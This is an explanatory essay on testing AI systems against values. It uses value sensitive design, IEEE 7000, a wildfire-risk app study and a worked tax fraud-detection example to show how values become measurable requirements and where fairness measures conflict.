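# Testing AI systems against value-based design requirements, from first mock-up to retirement

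## What does it mean to test an AI system against values?

Testing an AI system against values means checking whether it respects or advances things people have reason to care about, such as privacy, fairness and safety, as well as whether it does its job. A system can do its job well but do badly on these values, or the reverse. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary tax office that wants software to pick out the tax declarations its civil servants should examine more closely. The office builds an artificial neural network, a program that learns from data how much weight to give each of its inputs. The inputs might include the amount of tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and personal details such as age, sex and home address. The network outputs a yes or a no for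 each declaration.

Even if the network is good at finding fraud, most of its false alarms could involve one ethnic group, whose honest members would then face inspections that their neighbours don't. The network would still pass a test of function alone, which counts how much fraud it catches.

Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs is a weak remedy for bias, since a postal code can stand in for it. Bias can also come from the training data, if the sample is skewed or if the network learns to copy biased civil servants. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that even with all of these sources closed off, the network might behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote into it. They call such bias "emergent", because it is an unforeseen product of the way the system learned, and "opaque", because a person inspecting the network may not find it. So besides reading the design, somebody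 has to check what the tool does, for example by comparing how often it flags people from different groups.

Even before machine learning, a system could work well without being one that people should accept. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning borrow a 1993 example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, in which a computer asks applicants for unemployment benefits many personal questions and checks their answers for inconsistencies that might indicate fraud. Such a system could score highly on ease of use, but some people would still object to it on privacy grounds.

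### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design (VSD) is an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values throughout the process. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, began it in the 1990s. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace its roots to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design. The name first appeared in print in 1996. In 1999 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a VSD laboratory at the University of Washington. Two workshops, in 1999 and 2000, drew researchers from computer security, philosophy, design and other fields.

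In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) offer a working definition of a value as whatever matters to people in their lives, "with a focus on ethics and morality". Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, accepts this as a broad characterization but points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this doesn't make discrimination morally valuable. On van de Poel's account, a value is something people have reason to care about, whether or not they do. The difference matters for testing because a survey of contented users can't settle whether a system is acceptable, since a tax tool that burdens a minority might be popular with everyone else.

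Value sensitive design (VSD) combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, researchers work out which people a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In a technical investigation, they either examine how an existing system supports or hinders a value, or design a new system to support it.

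An early VSD project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how these fit together. Friedman and her collaborators broke informed consent down into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then assessed how well two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had met the criteria over five years from 1995. The browsers had improved in some respects, but in 1999 both still accepted all cookies by default, and neither told users about the potential harms and benefits of a particular cookie. Using these findings, the team redesigned a third browser, Mozilla, and evaluated the result with empirical studies.

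Deciding whom to study is a large part of the method. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are people it affects who don't use it, and designers tend to forget them. Friedman and colleagues cite computerized medical records, which designers have often built around the needs of insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy. In the tax example, the civil servants are direct stakeholders and the taxpayers are indirect ones. A biased tool would harm only the taxpayers, so a trial with civil servants alone could easily miss the harm.

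A study of an artificial office window gives some evidence that questioning indirect stakeholders as well as users changes the findings. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues covered an office window with a large screen showing live video of the plaza outside, and measured whether the view helped people working there recover from mild stress. The people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders, since their images appeared on the screen without their knowledge. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30 at length. More women than men worried about privacy. Men on the plaza expressed more concern than men who had sat in front of the screen, but the researchers found no such difference among women. If they had questioned only the office users, they would have underestimated how much men minded being watched.

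### From a value to a requirement

Values such as privacy and fairness are too general to test directly. A tester needs design requirements, which are specific statements of what the system must do or avoid. Van de Poel's values hierarchy is a scheme for turning values, at the top level, into design requirements, at the bottom. Norms form the middle level and spell out what it means to strive for or respect a value in a particular setting.

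If the designers of an app that handles health data value privacy and understand it as secrecy, a suitable norm is that the app should collect only the personal data it needs to function. Van de Poel derives from this that the app should, where possible, store data anonymously and delete it after some time. A tester can check whether the data has been deleted. Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking what purpose a requirement serves, which may reveal norms and values that nobody had written down.

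The bottom level can be very concrete. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by van de Poel, repeats his example of housing for hens. The value of animal welfare leads to the norm of enough living space, which leads to a required floor area of at least 450 square centimetres per hen, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of it.

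Figures like these involve a good deal of judgement, even though they look objective, because the hierarchy doesn't determine which norm follows from a value or which number follows from a norm. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI. They found that most of the technical investigations involved this kind of translation but few followed a structured method for it, which they regard as a major blind spot. They recommend that researchers replace the translation, or at least check it, by comparing the design with similar existing systems or by showing digital mock-ups to designers.

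### The four phases

Umbrello and van de Poel divide this work for AI into four phases, which designers repeat as they learn more. They illustrate the phases with Corona Datenspende, an app through which the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's disease control agency, asked people in April 2020 to donate health data from their smartphones and smartwatches. The app already existed, so they applied the phases to it retrospectively.

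The first step is context analysis, in which designers study the setting, including its social and political norms, and find out what the people in it care about. For the app, the setting was the pandemic, with its tension between protecting public health and keeping the economy going.

In the second phase, value identification, the designers draw on three sources. The first is the good that the system should bring about, which Umbrello and van de Poel take from the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals; the app serves the goal of good health and well-being. The second is a set of values that any AI system should respect. They adopt four from an expert group advising the European Union: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which requires that people can understand how the system works and that someone is accountable for it. The third is the context,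 which can raise concerns that a designer working only from a standard list of values could overlook. For example, the German government described the app as voluntary, but scholars pointed out that an employer or a public transport service might start to demand it.

In the third phase, designers use the values hierarchy to help formulate design requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel place seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI at the hierarchy's level of norms. One of these, situational fairness, requires designers to remove from the data any variables and proxies that are irrelevant to the outcome. For the tax tool, this would rule out postal codes that merely stand in for ethnicity.

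Prototyping is the fourth phase. Designers build early versions of the system and test whether they meet the requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel connect this with an established VSD method, the "value-oriented mock-up, prototype or field deployment". In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues classify it as a way of representing and eliciting values, in other words, of finding out what people care about by giving them something to react to. Umbrello and van de Poel broaden this purpose slightly, as they also want designers to use the method to check a design against requirements already on paper.

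In the second and third phases, values that a design promotes typically become criteria, which are goals the designers should meet as far as possible. Values that it must respect mostly become constraints, which are limits the system may never break. A test against a criterion gives a score that can be used to compare designs, while a test against a constraint gives a pass or a fail, and a high score elsewhere can't make up for a fail. If catching fraud is the tax tool's criterion and freedom from bias is its constraint, the office can't excuse a biased tool by pointing to the money it has recovered.

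Umbrello and van de Poel don't keep to this distinction entirely. One remedy they suggest for the tax tool is to have the network optimise for fairness as well as for fraud detection. Fairness then becomes a goal that can be traded off against fraud detection, unless somebody also sets a minimum for it. The health app raises a similar difficulty. Privacy is a value to respect, but "collect as little data as possible" sets no obvious point at which an app fails. It seems safer for designers to draw the distinction for each requirement than to assume that it comes with the value.

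The largest change that Umbrello and van de Poel propose to VSD is to extend the fourth phase, prototyping, to the system's entire life cycle, so that testing continues after release for as long as the system is in use. A system that met its requirements at the start may develop in unexpected ways. If it then fails to achieve its intended values, or has side effects that make other values relevant, the designers should redesign it and go through the cycle again. "Prototyping" is an odd name for a phase that includes monitoring a finished product in use, and van de Poel's 2024 account lists ongoing monitoring as a separate activity after prototyping and testing, but the difference is mostly a matter of naming.

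Studies that use VSD rarely report repeating any part of the cycle. Of the 37 studies in Cociancig and Heuer's review, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 carried out all three kinds, but only one reported repeating a phase. Some teams may have repeated work without reporting it, and the review excluded studies that modified VSD, as Umbrello and van de Poel do. Still, one in 37 is very low for a method that its proponents describe as iterative.

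### Meeting the requirements and having the right ones

Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements capture what matters. A system can pass one and fail the other. This happens easily with values, because turning a value into a requirement takes so much judgement.

In an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which the Delft Design for Values Institute quotes, designers who must build privacy into a hospital's patient records allow only specific, authorized staff to open particular fields. A tester can easily verify this by logging in as someone without permission, trying to open a restricted field, and checking whether the system blocks the attempt. But a critic might understand privacy as control over information about oneself, in which case only the patient should have access by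 default. That objection would stand even if the access controls worked flawlessly.

The same objection applies to the health app. Its deletion test is appropriate if privacy means secrecy. If privacy means control, Van de Poel notes, the app needs an interface where users can choose what to share with whom and later change their minds, and a database that records those choices. If privacy means contextual integrity, data should flow only where the norms of the setting allow, so a doctor may see it but an employer may not. The designers would then have to establish those norms in advance and build them into the app. Each conception needs its own tests, and passing one set is not evidence that the app would pass another.

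Validation can also reveal a requirement that nobody had thought of. In the cookie project, Friedman and her collaborators ran evaluations while building the new browser tools, which led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their original five. They worried that users who face constant requests for consent over trivial matters may be numb to them by the time an important one arrives, and that users who find the requests a nuisance may accept or decline by rote. A browser could therefore ask for permission at every turn, satisfy a checklist drawn from the original five criteria, and still undermine informed consent.

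Van de Poel uses the word "validate" for what prototypes do. Designers can have people use a prototype as intended and see whether it realises the value. They can also see what happens when people use it in unplanned ways, and whether it has consequences that call for further values. These checks go beyond the design requirements because they compare the prototype with the value itself.

It is less clear who should decide whether a set of requirements is the right one. Van de Poel suggests that the people involved deliberate together about which values there is good reason to pursue. He doesn't want designers or their clients to decide for themselves, and he doesn't think they can take stakeholders' opinions at face value. The people deliberating may well disagree. In the Delft lecture, he observed that different stakeholders can come up with very different hierarchies, and he proposed using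 the hierarchy to find out whether they disagree about what a value means, about a norm or a requirement, or about how much one value should give way to another.

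## How is a value turned into a test, and what does passing it show?

A design requirement becomes a test once someone decides what to measure and what result counts as a pass. These two decisions come below the three levels of the values hierarchy, and they can change whether a system passes as easily as the choice of a norm can.

### From a value to a pass mark

In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) break privacy down as far as design requirements. In a particular setting, stakeholders might take privacy to mean informed consent to the use of personal data, confidentiality of the data, and the ability to have the data erased. Designers could then implement consent as an opt-in, so that the system processes none of a person's data until that person explicitly agrees, and confidentiality through homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data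 without decrypting it.

The opt-in is easy to test. A tester could create 1,000 accounts, leave every consent box untouched, and count the accounts whose data the system processes anyway. The obvious pass mark is zero. But the norm was informed consent, and people tick boxes without reading, so this test doesn't show whether users are informed. To test that, the tester has to ask users what they agreed to and then decide how many may get it wrong, a number that the value of privacy doesn't supply.

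Designers pursue each lower item in the hierarchy for the sake of a higher one. Aizenberg and van den Hoven explain that the lower item might be a means to the value, a goal that contributes to it, something that merely enables it, or the removal of an obstacle to it. When the link between the item and the value is weaker, passing a test of the item is weaker evidence that the system supports the value. For instance, removing a default setting that shared everyone's data clears an obstacle to privacy, but users may still click "share all" on the next screen.

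Physical measurements also rest on choices, but engineers have more to check them against. An engineer who doubts a mercury thermometer can compare it with an electrical one, because well-tested theory explains how both respond to heat. No comparable theory explains how deletion times and opt-in rates relate to privacy. Two measures of privacy can disagree without either being faulty, because they may be measuring different things.

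The health app is an example, since each of the three conceptions of privacy that Van de Poel distinguishes needs its own test. The quantities and pass marks in this table are invented to show how a tester might specify each test.

| Privacy understood as | What the tester measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Share of test records that a technician can still recover, from the database or its backups, 31 days after collection | None |
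| Control | Share of test users who can find and withdraw a sharing permission within two minutes; share of those withdrawals that take effect in the database | 90%; all |
| Contextual integrity | Share of attempted transfers that match an agreed list of who may receive which data | All |

If the app deletes every record on time but has no sharing settings, it passes the test for secrecy and fails the one for control. If it keeps records for years because its users want a long history, it may pass for control and fail for secrecy. If it lets users send their heart data to an employer who has asked for it, it can pass for control and fail for contextual integrity, assuming the agreed list of permitted transfers keeps health data away from employers. Whoever writes that list largely decides the result for contextual integrity before the test is run.

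### How IEEE 7000 records the steps

IEEE 7000-2021 is a standard process for building values into a system's design and recording how they got there. The engineering association IEEE (2021) approved it in June 2021 and published it that September. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) adopted it in November 2022. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists four main processes: exploring the context and how the system will operate, eliciting and ranking values, identifying ethical value requirements, and risk-based design. A process for managing transparency runs alongside them.

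Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe the process in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 project, and Winkler belonged to its working group. The development team and a broad group of stakeholder representatives begin with three questions, drawn from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. They ask which values the system would affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale; what it would do in the long run to the character of those affected; and which of their own maxims or priorities, among those they think society should preserve, it affects.

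Stakeholders usually name many values. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform might violate a value and 63 positive values it might promote. The team sorts the responses into core values, such as privacy, and value qualities, the forms a core value takes in the setting. For example, not having a voice assistant's recordings sold is a quality of privacy. Stakeholders rarely mention everything relevant, so the team uses the law and the philosophical literature to add missing qualities to each core value.

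How a team elicits values can change which values it finds. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who studied an indoor tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy the most important issue. The other group had visited the shop and talked to customers instead of reading the list. It concluded that "helpfulness" mattered most, because customers were willing to share their location in return for quick service. Spiekermann and Winkler treat this as a reason not to start from lists, but only the second group had visited the shop, and the visit may have mattered more than the list.

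Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. One criterion is consistency with existing ethical guidelines, which for Spiekermann and Winkler also covers outside expectations such as law and human rights conventions. In the fashion shop, this might put privacy back above helpfulness, whatever the customers preferred.

For each pair of core value and value quality, the team writes an ethical value requirement. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, the value is privacy and the quality is informed consent, so the requirement is that a user can consent easily and in an informed way, with information that is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand. The team then looks for threats, meaning anything that could stop the system from meeting the requirement, such as a consent notice written in long legal sentences. For each threat, the engineers specify a control,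 a concrete system requirement such as showing a short summary before the full text. If the stakes are high, they also estimate how likely the threat is and how much damage it could do, and they document the risk that remains. Some requirements need no engineering. For example, the shop has to hire enough staff to answer the calls, or its tracking app will help nobody.

The team records each core value, quality, requirement, threat and control in a Value Register, which links them in a numbered chain. A tester who finds a failed control can trace it to the value at risk, and a critic can see where the team made a contestable choice.

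Entering a requirement in the register doesn't guarantee that it can be tested, however. Spiekermann and Winkler want each requirement made concrete, but they accept either an adjective, such as "comprehensible for laypeople", or a numerical threshold. Two testers could reasonably disagree about whether a notice is comprehensible. They would have much less room to disagree if the register required that eight out of ten laypeople be able to name everyone who will receive their data, although that threshold would still be the team's choice.

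Some evidence suggests that the process changes what teams design. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the process would bring an 80–85% change in how one designs a system, and would use it again. Evidence that the resulting systems respect values better is harder to find. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, points out that nobody had yet developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks, which a proper comparison would require.

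### Requirements for a wildfire tool that did not exist yet

A recent study from Los Angeles County shows how far a team can get in turning values into tests before the system exists. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, asked residents about a proposed smartphone app that would estimate a single property's wildfire risk from photographs and other data. Nobody had trained a model yet, and the residents saw eight sketched screens, which included an invented risk score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10 points.

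Thirty residents completed a 31-question survey between December 2025 and mid-March 2026. Seven took it during a 90-minute online town hall, where they also discussed the design, and the other 23 took it after watching a recording of the presentation. Two-thirds said they would be likely or very likely to use the app. Of the 28 who answered a question about concerns, 18 (64.3%) chose privacy or data security, 12 chose accuracy or uncertainty, and 11 chose the use of their photographs. Nineteen of 29 respondents selected cost as a barrier to acting on the app's advice, more than selected any other barrier.

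The researchers grouped these findings under nine "value dimensions", including privacy boundaries, fairness across neighbourhoods, and residents' authority to make decisions about their homes. For each, they recorded the supporting evidence, one or more provisional design requirements, and what might happen if designers ignored those requirements. Under privacy boundaries, for example, they combined the survey figure with one resident's worry, "Maybe selling my info to insurance companies." They concluded that the app should explain its data practices before any upload, let residents view and permanently delete what it stores, and get separate consent before sharing anything with third parties. They also want the app to stay independent of insurers by default. Residents should still be able to export their own records, since some hoped to show an insurer how well they maintained their property.

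Hosseini and colleagues used a small convenience sample. Only three respondents lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, the communities where the January 2025 fires did the most damage, so the paper presents its findings as exploratory. These limits matter less for discovering requirements than for counting opinions, because a single resident can raise a legitimate concern about insurers. But the list could still have important gaps, since someone who had lost a house might have raised issues that none of the 30 respondents did.

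Some requirements also follow less clearly from the evidence than others. The researchers support their requirement for a guided photo upload partly with a strong correlation (0.724 on a scale from −1 to 1) between residents' comfort with image-based assessment and their intention to use the app. The correlation doesn't show that better instructions would make anyone more comfortable. The residents' direct requests for clearer instructions are better evidence.

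Fairness can mean different things, which need different tests. When asked how fair the app would be across neighbourhoods, 76.7% of respondents answered somewhat or very fair, although there was no app whose fairness they could have observed. Town hall participants connected fairness with whether the assessment would account for wind, vacant lots, eucalyptus trees and badly maintained property next door. A tester could check this by changing the vegetation on a neighbouring plot in the input data and seeing whether the score changed. An engineer asked to test fairness would more likely compare error rates between neighbourhoods. The researchers' requirements cover both, since they call for an explanation of which shared conditions count and for an evaluation across neighbourhoods and housing types. But they set no limit on how much the results may differ, so the evaluation can't yet produce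 a pass or a fail.

### The tax tool's pass mark

For the tax office's fraud-detection tool, a value can be turned into a pass-or-fail test. The value is fairness. The norm is that honest people should not face more inspections because of the group they belong to. The requirement is that the rate at which the tool wrongly flags honest filers may be at most 2 percentage points higher in group B than in group A. The test measures the gap between the two rates, and the pass mark is 2 points.

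Limiting the difference between the groups' error rates, rather than the ratio, is a choice that affects which tools pass. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest filers in group A and 2.4% in group B, the gap would be 1.9 percentage points and the tool would pass, even though honest filers in group B would be almost five times as likely to be flagged. A limit on the ratio would fail this tool, but it would also fail one with rates of 0.01% and 0.05%, which would affect hardly anybody.

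Suppose that in a trial the tool wrongly flags 7.5% of honest filers in group B and 5% of those in group A. The gap is 2.5 points, which looks like a fail. But the trial covers only a sample of filers, and another sample would have given a somewhat different gap. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With n honest filers in each group, and the rates written as proportions, the usual approximation is:

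gap ± 1.96 × √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.075 × 0.925) / n]

| Honest filers per group | Wrongly flagged in A and B | 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 and 15 | −2.2 to 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 100 and 150 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 and 1,500 | 2.03 to 2.97 |

With 200 filers per group, the observed gap is a difference of five people, which is compatible with a large bias against group B or a slight one against group A. With 2,000, the tool clearly flags group B more often, but the true gap could still be above or below the 2-point limit. Only the sample of 20,000 shows that the gap exceeds the limit, because the whole interval lies above it. When the observed gap is this close to the limit, the office would need about 18,000 honest filers in each group to tell whether the true gap exceeds it.

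A minority may not have that many members. If the office could find only 2,000 honest filers in group B, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 3.7 points however many people it added from group A. The requirement may therefore be hardest to test for the people it protects.

The office must also decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. If it rejects the tool only when the whole interval lies above 2 points, the tool passes with either 200 or 2,000 filers, and the office can avoid rejecting a tool by running small trials. If it accepts the tool only when the whole interval lies below 2 points, the tool fails at every sample size in the table, and the supplier has a reason to pay for larger trials. The second rule seems better for a constraint that protects people who had no say in the matter.

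It is also hard to find out who is honest. Tax inspectors normally examine the declarations that the tool flags, so the office learns how many of those were false alarms. To work out the share of honest filers whom the tool flagged, the office also needs to know how many of the unflagged filers are honest. If it assumes that they all are, it will count fraud that the tool missed as honesty.

This can reverse the verdict. Suppose each group has 10,000 honest filers and the tool flags 500 of them in group A and 750 in group B, so the true rates are again 5% and 7.5%. The tool also catches all the fraud in group A but misses 1,000 fraudulent declarations in group B. If the office counts those 1,000 as honest, its rate for group B becomes 750 out of 11,000, or 6.8%. The gap shrinks to 1.8 points, and the tool passes because it is bad at catching fraud in group B.

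The remedy is to also audit a random sample of the unflagged declarations. The sample has to be random because inspectors who choose whom to audit will choose people they already suspect. In this example, auditing 1,000 of group B's unflagged declarations would be enough to bring the estimated rate within about 0.15 points of the true one, as far as missed fraud is concerned. However, the audits subject people nobody suspects to inspection, and their results reflect any bias of the inspectors, who might be quicker to call an error fraudulent when it comes from group B.

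### Fairness measures that conflict

The gap in wrongful flags is only one measure of the tool's fairness, and a tool that does well on it can do badly on another. Suppose 1,000 people in each group file a declaration, and fraud is twice as common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent declarations | 100 | 200 |
| Fraud that the tool catches | 80 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Honest filers whom it flags | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
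| Flags that are correct | 80 of 125 (64%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The tool catches fraud equally well in both groups. It also wrongly flags the same share of honest filers in each, so the gap in wrongful flags is zero and the tool passes the test. But a flag is weaker evidence of fraud in group A, where 36% of the people flagged are honest, compared with 20% in group B. A flagged taxpayer in group A could fairly complain that officials treat a flag as equally strong evidence in both groups.

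To resolve that complaint while still catching 80 fraudulent declarations in group A, the office would have to reduce the false alarms there from 45 to 20. Then 80% of flags would be correct in both groups. But the tool would wrongly flag 2.2% of honest filers in group A and 5% in group B, a gap of 2.8 points, so it would fail its original requirement.

Better programming alone can't remove the conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic. Write p for the share of filers who commit fraud, t for the share of fraud the tool catches, and q for the share of flags that are correct. Then:

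share of honest filers flagged = [p / (1 − p)] × t × [(1 − q) / q]

If t and q are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of honest filers flagged must also differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms or catches nobody. Other combinations of measures can be satisfied together, and the tool in the table satisfies two of the three.

Van de Poel describes four ways of dealing with conflicting values in a design, which also apply reasonably well to conflicting measures of one value. Designers can compare the options on a common scale and look for the best overall. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can specify the values differently, or they can look for a new design that avoids the conflict. In the tax case, minimum standards would work if the office tolerated some difference between the groups on both measures. With 27 false alarms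 in group A, the gap in wrongful flags would be exactly 2 points, and 75% of group A's flags would be correct, against 80% of group B's. A more accurate tool would also ease the conflict, which shrinks as false alarms become rare.

Which measure matters more to the office depends on what happens to people after a flag. If every flag leads to a gruelling inspection, how often the system flags honest people seems most important. If officers use flags as evidence when deciding whom to prosecute, it matters more that a flag is equally reliable for everyone. The fraud rates may also be misleading, because an office that has always inspected group B more closely will have found more fraud there.

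### What a pass proves

Even if a later version of the tool passed its test in a large sample that included random audits, we could still ask whether it respects fairness, which may mean three different things. Van de Poel, partly in work with the philosopher Peter Kroes, distinguishes intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are what the designers aim for. A system embodies a value if they designed it for that value and, because of that design, using it properly respects or furthers the value. Realised values are those that come about in actual use. A badly designed pacemaker is intended to serve its wearer's well-being but doesn't embody that value. A good pacemaker does, but may not realise it if a surgeon implants the device wrongly.

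Intended, embodied and realised values each need different evidence. Design documents, including a Value Register, show what the designers intended. A trial in which people use the system properly provides evidence about the embodied value, and observing real use provides evidence about the realised value. The emergent bias that worries Umbrello and van de Poel fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Nobody designed the tax tool to be biased, so its bias is a failure to embody fairness rather than an embodiment of unfairness. On van de Poel's view, this does not excuse the designers, who become obliged to redesign a system that systematically causes such harm.

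The embodied and realised values can differ even if the software works exactly as it did in the test. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest filers in group A and 6% in group B, which is well within the limit. Before starting an inspection, officers review the flags and dismiss any they find implausible. If they dismiss 40% of the flags on honest filers in group A but only 10% in group B, they inspect 3% of honest filers in group A and 5.4% in group B. The gap in inspections is 2.4 points, so the office would break the norm behind the requirement even though the tool would pass a test of its outputs.

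Similarly, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, think it unclear whether fairness measures calculated on a model reliably track who benefits and who bears the burden in practice. In their example, a publicly owned rail operator wants to use AI to screen job applicants. The software ranks the candidates, and busy reviewers may start at the top, so the order can influence the outcome separately from the scores. Holmes and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with questions such as "who is absorbing new risks?", then define fairness for that workplace before choosing indicators. They also want evaluators to record which indicators they can get from the model's outputs and which they can observe only in the workplace.

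*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, reports a significant gap between intended, embodied and realised values. For example, making a system explainable may give people an unjustified belief that it is trustworthy. The system would still pass a test that checks only whether it supplies an explanation.

Van de Poel concluded in 2024 that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embeds its intended values, and few good examples of projects that had addressed several values throughout the design process and then systematically evaluated the result. Proponents of value sensitive design (VSD) had recognised the problem earlier. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (2021), Friedman, Harbers and colleagues listed evaluation among the field's open challenges and asked what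 would count as evidence of success or failure. Early projects had mainly shown that the approach was possible. Friedman and colleagues suggested collecting failed projects alongside successful ones, and noted that it can be hard to tell whether the method failed or a designer applied it badly.

Some researchers have tried to test embodied values directly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports simulations that test how well two methods build moral values into AI. Such simulations can show that a method works, but only by the standard of moral behaviour that the experimenters chose.

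Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, propose asking people instead. A team and its stakeholders would design a chatbot's script in a workshop, and an independent designer would write another from the same brief without using the method. The chatbot's target users would then rate how well each script embodies the workshop's values and how well it matches their own. The comparison script is a strength because it provides, on a small scale, the parallel development that Winkler found missing. But the ratings measure what users perceive, and users may not notice that a friendly chatbot is storing their data. The survey would also leave out indirect stakeholders. Sadek and colleagues say that the lack of a standard measure was one of their significant struggles.

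Van de Poel's judgement still seems right if a good method means a general procedure that certifies a value. Testers can still do a fair amount without such a procedure. The most obvious improvement is to use several measures for each value. The tax office could report wrongful flags, the reliability of flags, missed fraud, and the hours of inspection that honest people undergo. If group B does worse on all four, the result is hard to attribute to the choice of measure. If the results conflict, the office at least knows that its verdict depends on that choice. It would need to set the pass marks beforehand, since otherwise it could publish whichever measure came out best.

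Another check is to have the people affected review the measure before anyone uses it. Taxpayers from both groups could look at a few worked cases, including one in which the tool passes, and say whether they would still have a complaint. Those who saw the figures of 0.5% and 2.4% would probably object to a limit on the difference alone. In the wildfire study, the researchers wrote the requirements themselves and have not yet done this check, but they plan to refine the requirements with residents later. Stakeholders may overlook something important or approve of a measure that harms others, so their review is better at exposing a bad measure than at proving that a measure is good.

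The tests of proper and unplanned use that Van de Poel recommends for prototypes would help here too. For the tax tool, proper use might mean that an officer reads the declaration before acting on a flag. A tester could compare this with what happens when officers have 200 flags to clear by Friday, or when a manager judges staff performance by the number of flags. If the gap between the groups stays below 2 points under all of these conditions, the claim that the tool respects fairness is much stronger than after the first test, although it covers only the kinds of misuse that the testers thought to try.

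## What can mock-ups and prototypes reveal before a system is built?

Most of the tests described so far need a working system, but designers can learn a good deal earlier by showing people a rough model and asking what it would be like to live with the real thing. This is the purpose of VSD's "value-oriented mock-up, prototype, or field deployment". A mock-up shows people what a system would be like but doesn't work. In a prototype, some or all of the functions work, or somebody simulates them. A field deployment puts the system into a real setting, as the researchers did with the artificial office window.

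Designers used all three long before VSD. Friedman and colleagues explain that VSD adapts them to bring out effects on direct and indirect stakeholders, conflicts between values, and the setting in which people would use the technology. A usability test checks only whether the intended users can do what they want quickly and without mistakes. An app that lets parents monitor a teenager's phone could do very well on such a test, because its intended users are the parents, not the teenager.

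In a 2010 study of this kind of app, Czeskis and colleagues showed parents and teenagers mock-ups that balanced security, privacy and notification in different ways. Participants responded first as direct stakeholders, such as the parent of a teenager who uses the app, and then as indirect stakeholders, such as a parent whose child has a friend with the app. This second parent had not installed the app, but another family's phone might still record where their child had been. The researchers used the responses to work out when the app should not collect certain data about teenagers or pass it to their parents, which a usability test would not normally examine.

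### From paper to working software

Mock-ups can be made cheaply from paper or clay. In a project on mobile phones and the safety of homeless young people, Yoo and colleagues gave participants both materials to build their own ideas. The participants included homeless young people, staff of the services that help them, and police officers. While they worked, the researchers introduced prompts, such as a young person's story about feeling unsafe, to make them reconsider their designs. People who build their own mock-ups can bring in values that the researchers would not have listed as options.

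Woelfer and Hendry used video in a 2009 study of information systems for homeless young people. They filmed three physical prototypes for presenting paper brochures, in clips lasting 1.5 to 3.5 minutes. Each clip emphasised a different value: respect, autonomy or trust. With video, everyone reacts to the same performance, but viewers can't try anything that the film doesn't show.

In a Wizard of Oz prototype, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Freier used one in 2008 to study whether children think an animated character deserves moral consideration. The children played tic-tac-toe with a character that seemed to respond to them, and Freier then interviewed them about it. The prototype suited this study much better than a drawing would have, because the question was how children regard a character that responds to them.

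In 2008, Davis built a working prototype on top of a computer simulation of land use and transport. It let residents explore how regional policies would affect their own households. People using a working prototype can object that a result doesn't fit their circumstances. The residents in the wildfire study could not do this, because the risk score of 72 on their screens was invented.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that a study done after a first prototype may reveal conflicts between values that nobody had identified, and so send the designers back to the conceptual work. They will probably be more willing to go back if it means giving up a week's work on cardboard rather than a year's work on software.

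### Eight mock-ups of security for heart implants

The best-documented study of this kind concerns pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which doctors can adjust by radio. In 2008, researchers showed that someone with cheap home-made equipment could change the settings of one model, make it deliver a large shock, or read private information about the patient. A password would keep strangers out, but here security conflicts with safety. A patient who arrives unconscious at an unfamiliar hospital can't tell anyone the password, and an implant that doctors can't access may be more dangerous than an unprotected one.

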